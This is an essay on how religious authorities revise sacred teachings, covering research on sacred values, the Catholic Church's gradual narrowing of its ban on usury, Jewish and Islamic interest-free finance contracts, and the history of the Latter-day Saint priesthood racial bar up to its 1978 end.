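# How religious authorities revise their own sacred teachings, and whether outsiders, including AI, can help

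## Sacred values, doctrine and who may change them

Religious authorities sometimes reverse or narrow a teaching that their members hold sacred, meaning that members would refuse to give it up for money or any other ordinary good. Who can change such a teaching varies from one religion to another, and within a single religion it often depends on whether the teaching counts as doctrine or as a rule that leaders adopted for a time.

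Three changes, two Catholic and one Latter-day Saint, show how far such revisions can go. The oldest is about lending. From at least 1150 to 1550, the Catholic Church taught that seeking any profit on a loan was usury, a mortal sin. Noonan (1993), in *Development in Moral Doctrine*, contrasts this with the present, when Catholics expect interest on their savings and the church assumes that lenders have a just claim to it.

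The second change concerns race. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which outsiders often call the Mormon church, ordains ordinary male members to its priesthood. A few Black men received the priesthood in the 1830s and 1840s, according to Book of Mormon Central's *Official Declaration 2* (2021), but in 1852 the church's president, Brigham Young, declared that Black men should not be ordained, at least not yet. In June 1978 the church announced a revelation that opened the priesthood to every faithful, worthy man.

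In the third case, the Catholic Church revised its teaching on Jews. CCJR's *Resources for the 60th Anniversary of Nostra Aetate in 2025* describes a long period in which Christians commonly believed that Jews were destined to suffer or live on the margins of society for rejecting Jesus. Many Christians also held Jews collectively guilty of killing God in the person of Jesus (the deicide charge). In *Nostra Aetate* (1965), the bishops of the Second Vatican Council declared that Jesus's death could not be blamed on all the Jews of his time, or on Jews today.

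### What makes a value sacred

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members reject any comparison with ordinary goods. Such a value need not be religious; their examples include racial equality and libertarians' commitment to individual autonomy. They caution that the definition covers what a community professes, which may differ from what people actually choose. This distinction matters for the history of usury.

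A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, as when someone offers money for a vote or for the right to adopt a child. A routine trade-off, such as buying a house, involves only ordinary values. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when a doctor can save only one of two dying children.

Tetlock and colleagues argue that a taboo trade-off provokes anger, even though the holder of the value could simply decline, because certain relationships require a person to deny that the comparison is possible at all. The difficulty of the comparison alone does not explain the anger, since people compare unlike things when they shop and feel no shame about it. A parent who works out a price for a child has already failed as a parent, whether or not a sale follows. On this account, an offer does damage before anyone accepts it, and the damage grows the longer someone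 considers it.

They tested this prediction on 228 participants, who read about a hospital administrator named Robert. He could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy, Johnny, or on other hospital needs such as equipment and salaries. Outrage at Robert averaged 1.51 on a seven-point scale when he quickly chose to save Johnny, 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought, and 5.71 when he kept the money for the hospital after long thought. When Robert instead had to choose between two sick children, participants judged him less harshly for deciding slowly (3.18) than quickly (4.37).

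What counts as taboo depends on the community. In a separate experiment with students from campus political groups, taboo trade-offs caused far more outrage overall than routine ones (4.48 against 2.68), but libertarians hardly minded them. Tetlock and colleagues also found that Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject "what if" questions that applied everyday causes to Bible stories, such as how Jesus would have turned out if Joseph had left Mary. A believer may therefore resent an argument about a sacred teaching in much the same way as an offer to buy it.

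Most of the early research relied on North American students and invented situations. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, instead surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, who all had a real stake in the issues. They classed participants as holding a sacred value if they rejected any trade over an issue, however great the benefit to their people. Of the settlers, 46% rejected any trade that meant giving up part of the Land of Israel.

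Each participant then judged one version of a hypothetical peace deal. In one set of deals, shown to settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank. A second version added a payment to Israel from the United States of $1 billion a year for 100 years. In a third, the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This concession had no material effect, since Israel already took in no refugees under the basic deal. The money softened opposition among people who had strong preferences but no sacred value at stake. Among those who held the value sacred, it increased both anger and support for violent resistance. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect. Among Palestinian students with sacred values, a matching Israeli concession cut the odds of intense anger and disgust roughly in half.

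These offers came from an adversary in a violent conflict, whereas a pope or church president addresses his own followers, so the effect may not be the same size. The results also leave room for compromise. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a violation of a sacred value once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic trade-off.

This may help explain how religious leaders word their revisions. The bishops who condemned hatred of Jews in 1965 wrote that they were "moved not by political reasons but by the Gospel's spiritual love". In their 1978 declaration, the leaders of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints described pleading with God for many hours in the temple and receiving an answer by revelation. Noonan finds a related pattern in four changes to Catholic teaching, including the one on usury, where the church replaced one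 principle with another it already taught. Leaders in these cases did not ask members to weigh a sacred teaching against a worldly benefit. This need not have been calculated, since leaders who share a sacred value would presumably find such a comparison as repellent as anyone else would.

### Doctrine, policy and practice

Doctrine is what a religious body officially teaches as true or binding. Policy consists of rules that leaders adopt and may change administratively, such as the minimum age for missionaries. Practice is what clergy and members do, whether or not a rule covers it.

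Religious bodies draw these lines in different places. In *Doctrine* (2016), Sweat, MacKay and Dirkmaat, who taught church history at Brigham Young University, use "doctrine" more broadly, for anything the Latter-day Saint church teaches with authority, and sort it into four types. They use baptism as an example. The teaching that baptism is necessary for salvation is core and cannot change. The teaching that living members may be baptized on behalf of the dead is supporting. The requirements to perform these baptisms in a temple and to keep records are policy. How the dead accept them is "esoteric", meaning God has not fully revealed it.

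The scheme fits baptism well but the racial bar much less well. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Official Declaration 2, 'Every Faithful, Worthy Man'* (2002), part of a student manual, calls the bar a "policy" with a basis in scripture. The church's *Official Declaration 2*, an entry in a scripture guide, calls the text that ended the bar a "doctrinal statement". If the bar was only a policy, it is unclear why lifting it took a statement of doctrine. Dallin H. Oaks, then one of the church's apostles, doubted in 1988 that anyone could separate policy from doctrine in a religion built on continuing revelation, the belief that God still gives binding guidance through the church's president (quoted in *1978 Revelation on Priesthood*).

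Catholic history has a similar ambiguity. Noonan writes that popes, bishops and theologians denied religious liberty to heretics for over 1,200 years. When the Second Vatican Council proclaimed religious freedom a human right in 1965, its bishops referred to the earlier record as conduct that had occurred through "the vicissitudes of history". Leaders have an interest in describing it this way because it makes the doctrine look unbroken. A better test of whether a rule was doctrine is how the religious body taught it while it was in force. By that test the ban on usury was doctrine, because popes and three councils stated it and theologians taught it unanimously.

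### Who may change each

The power to revise a teaching can belong to one office, a small group that must agree, or scholars who have no common superior.

| | Catholic Church | Latter-day Saint church | Rabbinic and Islamic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctrine** | The pope, alone or together with a council of bishops | The president, with the unanimous support of his counselors and the Twelve Apostles | No single office; scholars reinterpret, and a new reading holds where others follow it |
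| **Policy** | The pope for the whole church, a bishop for his diocese | The same senior leaders, through letters and handbooks | Local rabbis and courts; in some countries a state religious authority |
| **Practice** | Clergy and laity, sometimes ahead of the official rule | Members and local leaders, within the handbooks | Communities, whose settled custom can carry legal weight |

In the Catholic Church, the magisterium, or teaching authority, belongs to the pope and the bishops. A pope can act alone, as Pius XI did in 1924 when he dissolved the marriage of two non-Catholics so that the man could marry a Catholic. In Noonan's view, this altered the meaning of bigamy. A council's decrees bind no one until the pope approves them. The bishops approved the declaration on the Jews by 1,763 votes to 250, according to JTA's *Text of the Ecumenical Council Declaration Relating to Jews*, a news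 report from before Pope Paul VI promulgated the declaration.

Latter-day Saints revise their teachings through revelation, but they also require agreement. In 1978 the president, Spencer W. Kimball, took the revelation first to his two counselors, then to the Twelve Apostles and then to the other General Authorities, the church's senior leaders. According to the official account, reproduced by Book of Mormon Central (2021), the apostles and the other leaders approved it unanimously. A general conference of the church accepted it on September 30. An ordinary member cannot change doctrine this way. In 1833, after a Vermont woman named Jane Sherwood reported visions of angels and of God, the leader of her congregation wrote to headquarters for advice. Joseph Smith, the church's founder, replied that the church was not bound to receive a revelation from anyone without the proper ordination and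 authority, as Sweat and colleagues recount.

Rabbinic and Islamic law have no counterpart to either arrangement. A rabbi answers a legal question in a responsum, and a mufti, a scholar qualified to give opinions on Islamic law, answers in a fatwa. Both say they are interpreting a law whose scriptural source nobody may amend, and neither can bind believers everywhere. (Twelver Shia Islam is more hierarchical. Lay believers are expected to follow a senior living jurist, but they choose which one.) Tradition credits Rabbi Gershom of Mainz with a ban on polygamy around the year 1000. Jews in northern Europe adopted it, while many communities in Muslim lands did not. In a modern Islamic dispute over interest, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, ruled in 1989 that Muslims could accept the returns on certain state savings certificates. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, another prominent scholar, published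 a rebuttal, and believers had to decide whom to follow.

### Legitimacy, correctness and acceptance

Arguments about a revised teaching often mix three separate questions: whether the right body decided by the right procedure (legitimacy), whether the new teaching is right (correctness), and whether members adopt it (acceptance). Any claim about correctness must name the standard used, because a teaching can fit a tradition's scriptures and precedents and still be wrong by some other moral standard.

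Usury shows how a religious authority can have the right to settle a question and still settle it wrongly. The Council of Vienne (1311–1312) declared that anyone who stubbornly maintained that usury was no sin should be punished as a heretic. Under Catholic rules, the council had the authority to settle the matter. Yet it is hard to see how both its teaching and the modern acceptance of interest can be correct, unless the old ban is read narrowly, as a ban on profit without a just title. Noonan accepts that this reading is formally possible, but he thinks the old rule has disappeared in emphasis and practice.

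The debate over religious freedom at the Second Vatican Council shows the same gap from the other side. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, a leader of the minority, protested that the draft took its ideas from "Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau" and contradicted what earlier popes had solemnly taught. His side lost a properly conducted vote, but the vote did not answer his objection, which was about the teaching's content and its fidelity to the past.

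Many believers would resist so sharp a separation between a legitimate procedure and a correct result, because they think God guides the body that decides. Sweat and colleagues quote M. Russell Ballard, an apostle of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, who taught that when the church's top leaders speak with a united voice, "it is the voice of the Lord for that time". For a Latter-day Saint, a legitimate procedure is therefore strong evidence that the result is correct. The phrase "for that time" still leaves room for revision, and in *Approaching Latter-day Saint Doctrine* the church states that it does not rule out future changes to its teachings. Someone who does not believe in this guidance has no reason to infer from the procedure that the result is correct.

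Acceptance is harder to observe than a vote. The conference of September 1978 voted unanimously to accept the new rule, but a public vote to support one's leaders is weak evidence of private conviction. In rabbinic law, acceptance also helps give a ruling its authority, and a decree such as Rabbi Gershom's has force largely because communities adopted it.

### Four kinds of insider

People who say that a religion must reform itself "from the inside" may have any of four people in mind.

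A member belongs to the community but may have no power over its teaching, like Jane Sherwood, whose visions bound nobody. An office-holder has a formal part in the decision, as Kimball did in 1978 and as Lefebvre did at the council, where he opposed the change. Someone raised in the tradition knows its texts and habits from childhood, whether or not they still belong. The philosopher Baruch Spinoza grew up in Amsterdam's Portuguese Jewish community, which expelled him in 1656, and he later drew on his education there in his critical study of the Bible.

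The fourth kind argues from the tradition's own premises and may never have belonged to it. John Henry Newman was still an Anglican in the 1840s when he put forward his theory of how Catholic doctrine develops. He is an imperfect example because he was about to convert and was coming to accept the premises he argued from. Someone can also reason from premises they reject, to show believers what follows from them.

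Members do not always respect these distinctions. Tetlock and Oppenheimer (2008), in *The boundaries of the thinkable*, suggest that people who ask what is so special about a group's sacred values look to the group like stupid or malicious outsiders. If so, a lifelong member could lose standing just by asking. Influence can also come from people who are insiders in none of these senses. According to a review in the Jesuit magazine *America*, a later book by Noonan found that opposition to slavery and support for religious freedom took hold among Protestants and rationalists well before the Catholic Church adopted them, and that these groups influenced Catholic thought. The Protestants shared the Bible with the bishops they influenced, but many of the rationalists accepted neither the church's authorities nor its scriptures, and they had no vote at any council.

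## Usury: how a ban on lending for profit was narrowed

### The ban at its strictest

The medieval ban covered more than the excessive rates that "usury" usually means today. A man who lent 100 and asked for 101 back broke it, even if the borrower was rich.

The ban rested on scripture and on an argument from reason. Exodus and Deuteronomy forbid Israelites to take interest from one another, and in Luke's gospel Jesus tells his followers to lend "hoping nothing thereby". Pope Urban III read the verse in Luke as a binding command in the 1180s. The Jesuit Arthur Vermeersch argued in a 1913 encyclopedia article, now online as Catholic Answers' *Usury*, that until the ninth century church law mainly forbade clergy to lend at interest. He also argued that early theologians denounced lenders who preyed on the poor but hardly considered moderate rates. If he is right, the church widened the ban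 before narrowing it.

In 1139, according to EWTN's *Second Lateran Council*, the bishops condemned the "ferocious greed of usurers", declared them infamous for life and denied them Christian burial unless they repented. By 1179 lending at a profit was so common that many people practised it "as if it were permitted", as *Third Council of Lateran 25* puts it. The bishops that year barred notorious usurers from communion and suspended any priest who buried one. In 1274 the Second Council of Lyons renewed the rule against usury, a vice that, in the translation on SermonIndex, "devours souls and swallows up property".

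Some towns had passed statutes that let lenders collect usury and forced debtors to pay it. The Council of Vienne (1311–1312) excommunicated officials who made such laws, gave them three months to repeal existing ones, and ordered moneylenders to open their accounts. It also made stubborn defense of usury a heresy and required bishops and inquisitors to enforce that rule.

A usurer also had to give the money back. Pope Alexander III said that he had no power to release anyone from this duty, which implies that he saw the ban as more than a church rule he could waive.

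Thomas Aquinas gave the argument from reason its best-known form around 1270. A house survives being lived in, so its owner can keep it and charge rent for its use. Drinking wine uses it up, so a merchant who charged once for the wine and again for its use would be charging twice for one thing. In *On Usury*, Aquinas classed money with wine, because people use money by spending it. A lender who wants his 100 back and also a fee for its use is trying "to sell what does not exist". It follows that a loan passes ownership to the borrower, who then carries the risk of losing the money and keeps any profit he makes with it.

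### Payment without usury

The ban covered only loans of money or other consumable goods that the borrower had to repay in kind. It did not cover rent, sales or partnerships. If one merchant put up 100 and another did the trading, they could divide the profit, because the investor still owned his money and could lose it. A lender who wanted a lawful return therefore had to justify the payment by something other than the loan itself, or arrange the deal as something other than a loan.

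Theologians called the separate reasons "extrinsic titles", since they arose from the lender's circumstances and not from the loan itself. The easiest to accept was a loss the lender suffered by lending. Suppose a man lends his neighbour the 100 he had set aside to mend his roof, and rain does 8 worth of damage before the neighbour repays him. Aquinas allowed the two to agree on compensation, since the lender would be avoiding a loss and not selling the use of his money.

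Compensation for forgone profit was harder to justify than compensation for losses. A merchant who lends 100 he would have traded with may miss a profit of 10, but Aquinas held that he could not charge for it, because nobody may sell what he "has not yet and may be prevented in many ways from having". In the fifteenth century the Franciscan preacher Bernardino of Siena replied that money a merchant has already committed to trade is more than coin and carries the seed of a profit. This argument loosened the ban more than compensation for losses did, because in a trading city almost anyone with money to lend could have invested it.

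Theologians also long disagreed over whether a lender could charge for the risk of losing his money. In the 1230s, Pope Gregory IX ruled against a lender who charged a sea merchant extra for taking on the danger of the voyage. By the end of the sixteenth century, according to Vermeersch, the best authors accepted payment for loss, forgone gain and risk, as well as a penalty for late repayment.

The annuity contract raised money without a loan. A farmer who needed 100 sold an investor the right to receive 5 a year from his land. The investor could never demand the 100 back, though the farmer could usually end the payments by returning it. In law this was the purchase of an income, much like buying a field, and two fifteenth-century popes, Martin V and Callixtus III, approved versions of it. Sellers then began to offer annuities backed by their future earnings instead of land. Pope Pius V tried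 to stop this in 1569 by requiring that every annuity be backed by productive property.

The church also approved a kind of lender. From the 1460s Franciscan friars helped Italian towns set up charitable pawn banks, the *montes pietatis*, which lent small sums to the poor against a pledge and charged a few percent to pay for staff and premises. The friars meant them to replace private moneylenders, many of them Jewish, and some campaigned for them with bitter sermons against Jews. Dominican and Augustinian critics objected that any charge on a loan was usury, whatever it paid for. In 1515 Pope Leo X, with the Fifth Lateran Council, approved the banks, provided they charged only enough to cover their costs. He also excommunicated anyone who went on preaching against them, whereas two centuries earlier the Council of Vienne had threatened people who said that usury was no sin.

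### The triple contract

An ingenious way around the ban combined three agreements between the same two people. In the first, an ordinary partnership, an investor puts 100 into a merchant's business and can expect a gain of 10, though he might earn much more or lose money. In the second, the merchant insures the 100, and the investor gives up 3 of his expected gain as the premium. In the third, the investor sells the remaining 7, which is still uncertain, to the merchant for a certain 5. The amounts are illustrative, though 5 percent was a common rate.

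The table shows what the investor would have at the end of the year under each arrangement.

| | Venture gains 30 | Venture gains 10 | Venture loses 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership alone | 130 | 110 | 60 |
| Partnership with insured principal | 127 | 107 | 97 |
| All three agreements | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Forbidden loan at 5 percent | 105 | 105 | 105 |

The last two rows are identical. Defenders of the contract replied that the result did not matter if each step was lawful and fairly priced. A merchant could insure his cargo with a stranger and still own it, so an investor could presumably insure his capital with his partner. People also sold uncertain things, such as a fisherman's next catch, for a fixed price. If an investor could make these three agreements with three different people, it was hard to say why making them with one person was a sin.

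Opponents replied that a partner may claim a share of the profit because he bears an owner's risk of losing his money, so an investor who has shed every risk has no such claim. The merchant, meanwhile, bears the same risk as a borrower. Judged by who carries the risk, the opponents were right that this was a loan. The defenders' case depends on treating each promise as a separate sale, and on the premiums being genuine, since an investor who gave up only a token amount for his insurance would be making a disguised loan.

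In 1515, Johann Eck, a German theologian who later became one of Luther's chief opponents, defended the 5 percent contract in a public debate at Bologna. He had support from the Fugger banking family of Augsburg, which had a stake in the outcome.

### Resistance and late acknowledgement

In 1586 Pope Sixtus V condemned partnerships that guaranteed the investor's capital and promised him a fixed return, a description that closely fits the triple contract. But some theologians took him to mean only partnerships used as a cover for usury, and they kept defending contracts with a fair premium. Vismara (2018) finds that early modern Jesuits, often thought of as uniformly lenient, also disagreed among themselves about lending at interest.

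By then one scriptural support for the ban had weakened. Noonan identifies the Spanish Dominican Domingo de Soto as the first major scholastic theologian to challenge the reading of "lend freely" as a strict command. On the newer reading, Jesus was urging generosity and setting an example. Soto still thought usury unjust by nature, so his reading made the ban depend more on the argument from reason, the part that new kinds of credit were making hardest to defend.

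Church authorities resisted attempts to redefine the sin itself. When some French writers in the seventeenth century proposed that usury meant only oppressive interest, the theologians of the Sorbonne declared that it meant any interest, however small. Pope Innocent XI condemned the suggestion that a lender commits usury only when he demands interest as a right and not as a favour. *From Leviticus to Political Economy*, a chapter of a nineteenth-century history hostile to the church's record on science, presents both episodes as obstruction. The episodes also show the authorities understood that a new definition would have abolished the ban.

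The fullest papal statement on usury came in 1745. A dispute had broken out in Italy over a particular contract, while Scipione Maffei, a scholar from Verona and a friend of the pope, was defending moderate interest in print. In *Vix Pervenit*, a letter to the bishops of Italy, Benedict XIV reports that he called together cardinals, theologians and canon lawyers, who met in July and August and agreed unanimously on five points. The first was the old rule that a loan by its nature requires the return of only as much as the borrower received. In the English version, "any gain which exceeds the amount he [the lender] gave is illicit and usurious". The second rejected the excuses that the gain is small, or that the borrower is rich and will put the money to profitable use.

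In the third point, Benedict XIV accepted that extrinsic titles may sometimes justify a payment, and that people may earn an honest return through contracts other than loans. In the fourth, he required such contracts to be fair. In the fifth, he warned against assuming that some title or alternative contract is always available. He wrote that this assumption contradicted scripture, the church's judgement on usury and common sense, because people often have a duty to help a neighbour with a simple loan. He did not rule on the disputed contract, since documents were missing, and he told theologians on both sides to stop insulting each other.

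Confessors then had to apply this to parishioners who earned interest under new civil laws. France legalised interest in 1789, and Quebec's laws also became more permissive. Hudon (1993) describes how Quebec's priests had to decide whether to refuse absolution to people who lent at interest. Priests and bishops elsewhere sent similar questions to Rome. The Holy Office, which was responsible for doctrine, and the Sacred Penitentiary, which handled matters of conscience, answered that confessors should not trouble penitents who took the legal rate, as long as the penitents were willing to obey any later ruling. In 1833 Luigi Fransoni, the archbishop of Turin, introduced a 56-page collection of these answers from 1822 onward, the Catholic Church's *Sanctae apostolicae sedis responsa circa lucrum ex mutuo*.

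The replies did not change the theory. In the 1830s Rome told confessors to leave lenders alone, but in 1836 the Holy Office also declared that *Vix pervenit*, Rome's strictest modern text on usury, applied to the whole church. A French priest, Morel, wrote in *La question economique* that Catholics' conduct on loans was now very different from that of their ancestors, as the documents authorising it showed. Vermeersch counts him among a few French Catholics who thought Rome was merely tolerating an evil to avoid a worse one.

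The 1917 Code of Canon Law settled the practical question in a single canon. It repeated that a contract to lend consumable goods does not in itself give a right to profit, but added that agreeing on interest at the rate set by civil law "is not in itself unlawful" unless that rate is clearly excessive. *Usury and the Morality of Simple Interest*, an online essay that defends the continuity of the teaching, quotes this wording. The current Code, from 1983, has no equivalent canon.

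### What moved the teaching

Noonan names several causes that converged in the sixteenth century. Europe's economy became more commercial, theologians began to give weight to the experience of decent Christians who were bankers, and they re-examined doubtful contracts in light of ones they already accepted. "Perhaps above all", he writes, they shifted their attention from the loan itself to the lender and the investment he gave up.

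Commerce created pressure for change, but the timing does not match very well. The bishops of 1179 already complained that people were leaving other business to lend, and the towns that Vienne threatened already had laws that allowed usury. Trade had put pressure on the ban for centuries while the official teaching grew stricter. A commercial economy made the later change possible but did not determine its timing or form.

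Theologians learned from bankers what money was worth to people who dealt in it every day. The Jesuit Leonard Lessius, writing in 1605, drew on the practice of the Antwerp exchange to argue that merchants could charge for going without their cash, even when they could not point to a specific deal they had missed. The bankers had a stake in the outcome, as the Fuggers' support for Eck shows, but their evidence still mattered because it undermined the factual premise that money in a merchant's chest was idle.

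The theologians' own arguments shaped the change. A confessor who believed that the ban came from God could not set it aside just because trade was booming, but he could accept that a particular payment was compensation and not usury. Each distinction also made the next one easier to accept. Once a lender could claim compensation for profit he had forgone, it was easier to argue that he could charge simply for parting with his money.

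Protestant writers probably had little to do with the early stages. Luther, Melanchthon and Zwingli all condemned lending at interest. Calvin accepted it on loans to the rich, but he set out his view in the 1540s, thirty years after Eck's debate and the approval of the pawn banks. His follower Salmasius developed it into a system only in the following century. Protestant influence is more plausible later. Vermeersch notes that Maffei's opinion resembled Calvin's, but this does not prove that Maffei borrowed it, and Benedict XIV rejected the argument that interest was acceptable if the borrower was rich. Civil law seems to have mattered more in the final step, when Rome was answering questions from confessors whose penitents were doing what the state now permitted.

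### Reversal or clarification

Noonan argues that the teaching became "substantially different" from medieval doctrine, partly because Jesus's words were reinterpreted. He allows that the old rule may survive formally.

Cardinal Avery Dulles, an American Jesuit theologian, disagreed in *Development or Reversal?*, his First Things review of a later book by Noonan. He argued that the biblical rules protected the destitute from the rich. When lenders began to finance industry and commerce, moralists learned to allow them fair payment for their expenses, their risks and the lost use of their money. He concluded that the church "clarified rather than overturned" its teaching, and that it still condemns usury in the sense of exorbitant interest.

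Dulles's last point is the weakest part of his reply, because the medieval ban was not about exorbitant interest. *Is Usury Still a Sin?*, in The Distributist Review, observes that the classical question was whether a loan contract can by itself ever justify interest. The Sorbonne rejected a definition close to Dulles's, and Benedict XIV wrote that even a moderate gain was usury.

Vermeersch offers a more careful defence. He admits that extrinsic titles cannot explain modern practice, because Catholics may lend at interest even when no such title exists. He relies on the theory of the just price, which holds that a thing is worth what people in general would give for it, even if it is useless to its owner. When profitable investments were rare, having money on hand had no such general value. Now that anyone can invest, having money on hand is valuable, and a lender may charge for giving it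 up. On this view, the church was right both to condemn interest in the past and to allow it now.

This defence keeps the rule that a loan as such earns nothing, but if every loan of money now deprives the lender of something with a market price, the rule forbids almost nothing. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Benedict XIV's fifth point. He warned against assuming that a title to payment is always available, and Vermeersch concludes that one now effectively is. Vermeersch would reply that the economy had changed between 1745 and 1913. His claim about the earlier economy is also open to doubt, since Bernardino and the Antwerp merchants had found plenty of uses for money long before 1745.

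*A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr* (1999), by a former law clerk of Noonan's, argues that the two sides are partly discussing different things. She separates three levels at which a teaching can change. At the level of the act, lending at interest went from forbidden to permitted. At the level of theory, "lending money at interest is always wrong" became a rule for precapitalist societies. At the level of official teaching, she finds usury the most radical of the five changes Noonan had discussed, which also included slavery and religious freedom. The ban had so much authority behind it that it had seemed irreversible.

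Vermeersch answered this difficulty by arguing that *Vix pervenit* was not infallible, because the pope addressed it only to Italy's bishops, and that the Holy Office could not make it infallible in 1836 by extending it. *A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr* points out that Catholics who want to revise the ban on contraception use the same kind of argument. This helps explain why the dispute over usury still matters. Conceding that the church reversed itself on usury supplies a precedent for changing its teaching on contraception. Anyone who accepts the first change but opposes the second needs an argument about marriage and human nature, because the status of the documents will not be enough. A sympathetic review of Noonan's book, *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2006), likewise calls his evidence compelling but asks how authoritatively the church had taught each point.

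On balance, Noonan has the better case about what Catholics were taught. A fifteenth-century confessor would have told a lender that taking 5 percent on a plain loan, with no special loss or risk, was a mortal sin, while a confessor today would say it is not. Whether both answers rest on the same principle depends on how much content a principle can lose and still count as the same one.

### Traditions that kept the rule

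Jewish and Islamic scholars faced similar commercial pressure, and they kept the prohibition in force while developing contracts that comply with it. The biblical rule covers loans between Jews, not loans to gentiles, though Strack, a German scholar of Judaism, cites a nineteenth-century Jewish textbook that allowed charging gentiles only the moderate rate set by local law or custom.

For dealings between Jews, rabbis developed the *heter iska*, or "venture permit", which became a standard document in Poland around 1600. In a common form, the recipient of 100 treats 50 as an interest-free loan and 50 as an investment that still belongs to the supplier. The recipient trades with the whole sum, and the supplier is entitled to the profit on the invested half. The recipient gets a small wage for managing that half, because unpaid work for a lender could itself count as interest. If the business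 loses 40, the supplier bears 20 of the loss.

The document then sets a fixed sum, say 5, that the recipient may pay to settle the supplier's share of the profit without accounting for what he actually earned. If he claims that he lost money, he must prove it, typically with reliable witnesses, and if he claims that he earned less than expected, he must swear a solemn oath. Most people would rather pay the 5. The outcome is usually the same as under the triple contract, except that the supplier can still lose money if a loss is proven. Israeli banks use a general *heter iska* to cover their business with Jewish customers.

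The Qur'an forbids *riba*, which most jurists take to include interest on loans, but it permits trade. Islamic banks therefore rely heavily on a sale called *murabaha*. A customer who wants a car priced at 100 asks the bank to buy it. The bank does so, then sells him the car for 110, payable over a year, after disclosing its cost and markup. The bank must bear the risk of damage while it owns the car, and it may not profit from late payment, so many banks send late fees to charity.

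Critics say the markup in *murabaha* is interest under another name, and banks often base it on market interest rates. Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani jurist who helped to shape modern Islamic finance, accepts *murabaha* under strict conditions but considers it second best and would prefer banks to share profits and losses. Jurists have also rejected some arrangements. In one, a customer who wants cash buys metal from the bank on credit for 110 and has the bank sell it immediately for 100. In 2009 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of scholars linked to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, ruled against this when the bank arranges the whole sequence, because the customer ends up with 100 in cash and a debt of 110.

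## The 1978 Latter-day Saint revelation on the priesthood

Unlike the Catholic Church, which never announced an end to its ban on usury, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints formally ended its racial bar to the priesthood. Its leaders did so in a four-paragraph letter dated June 8, 1978 and released the next day. They did not explain the old rule in the letter or say where it had come from. Over the previous thirty years or so, they had narrowed the rule, dropped some of the arguments for it and disagreed about what it would take to end it.

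The fullest account is *Spencer W. Kimball and the Revelation on Priesthood* (2008) by Edward L. Kimball, whose father, Spencer, was the church president who signed the letter. Edward used his father's journal and interviewed many of the leaders involved. His father corrected a draft of the story a month after the events, and in 1982 the secretary to the First Presidency (the president and his two counselors) read to Edward from the minutes. Edward taught law at Brigham Young University (BYU), which the church owns, and wrote as a believer who wanted to honor his father. His account of how the bar began can be checked against the work of historians outside the leadership, and it largely agrees with them. Readers can't check his account of the 1978 meetings this way, because only church leaders were in the room and researchers have no general access to the minutes.

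### What the bar covered

Almost every active Latter-day Saint man holds the priesthood, and boys usually receive its lower offices from the age of 12. Before 1978, a Black man who joined the church could not serve a mission, lead a congregation, or give his own sick child a priesthood blessing. When Joseph Freeman's infant son had a high fever in 1976, Freeman held the boy while another member, Fujio Abe, gave the blessing.

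The bar also kept Black men and women out of the temple's main rites: the endowment, in which a member makes covenants with God, and the sealing, which joins husband, wife and children for eternity. Latter-day Saints believe that people need these rites to reach the highest degree of salvation. Black people could still join the church by baptism, teach classes, work as secretaries and take part in the music. Black women could visit other members at home on the church's behalf, but Black men could not, because for men this was a priesthood duty.

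The rule was based on ancestry. Dark-skinned men from Polynesia or Australia could receive the priesthood, while a man who looked white but had one known African ancestor could not. In 1959 Spencer Kimball, then an apostle, met a Brazilian member with about 5 percent African ancestry and wrote in his journal, "My heart wanted to burst for him."

### Where the bar came from

Joseph Smith, the church's founder, does not seem to have enforced a ban on ordaining Black men. He knew that Elijah Abel, a Black convert, became an elder in March 1836 and a seventy, a preaching office, that December. The historian Newell Bringhurst notes that the church newspaper listed Abel as a minister of the gospel that year. Another Black man, Walker Lewis, became an elder in Massachusetts in 1843 or 1844.

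Smith's successor, Brigham Young, is the first president known to have stated the bar. In February 1849 he said that God had cursed Cain's descendants with blackness and denied them the priesthood. According to the University of Utah's *Brigham Young articulates a racial priesthood restriction, February 5, 1852*, he gave his most forceful speech on the bar to the territorial legislature, while debating the apostle Orson Pratt, who wanted Black men to have the vote. Young had already told the legislators about the bar on January 23, 1852, and University of Utah historians consider that the first known public statement of it by a church president.

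Young took responsibility for the rule. In the shorthand record, which the B. H. Roberts Foundation publishes as *LaJean Carruth transcribes of Brigham's speech instituting the priesthood and temple restrictions*, he tells the legislators that he is declaring it even if no prophet or apostle had done so before. He said Black people were children of Cain, who murdered his brother Abel, and could not receive the priesthood until the last of Abel's posterity had received it. George Q. Cannon, a later member of the First Presidency, took this to mean that they must wait until Abel had children in the next life. But Young also promised that Black people would one day have every blessing that white members had.

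If Young had known of a ruling by Smith, he had an obvious reason to cite it in that debate. In 1879 two men who had known Smith, Zebedee Coltrin and Abraham Smoot, attributed the bar to him. John Taylor, who had served as an apostle under Smith for more than five years, did not back them up. He thought the early church had made mistakes and let them stand, as Lester Bush notes in a passage that the B. H. Roberts Foundation reproduces in *Lester Bush offers source on how John Taylor felt Joseph was wrong*. In 1908 Joseph F. Smith, a nephew of the founder and by then president of the church, said without offering evidence that Joseph Smith had declared Abel's ordination void. Yet in 1879 Joseph F. Smith had noted that Abel held two certificates of his office, one of them issued in Utah.

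The historian Ronald Esplin has argued that the bar may go back to Smith's lifetime rather than having begun with Young, because Young's words in 1849 sound like a reference to an existing practice. But Esplin knows of no statement by Smith of such a rule, and Abel went on serving while Smith was alive.

### Cain, Pharaoh and the life before birth

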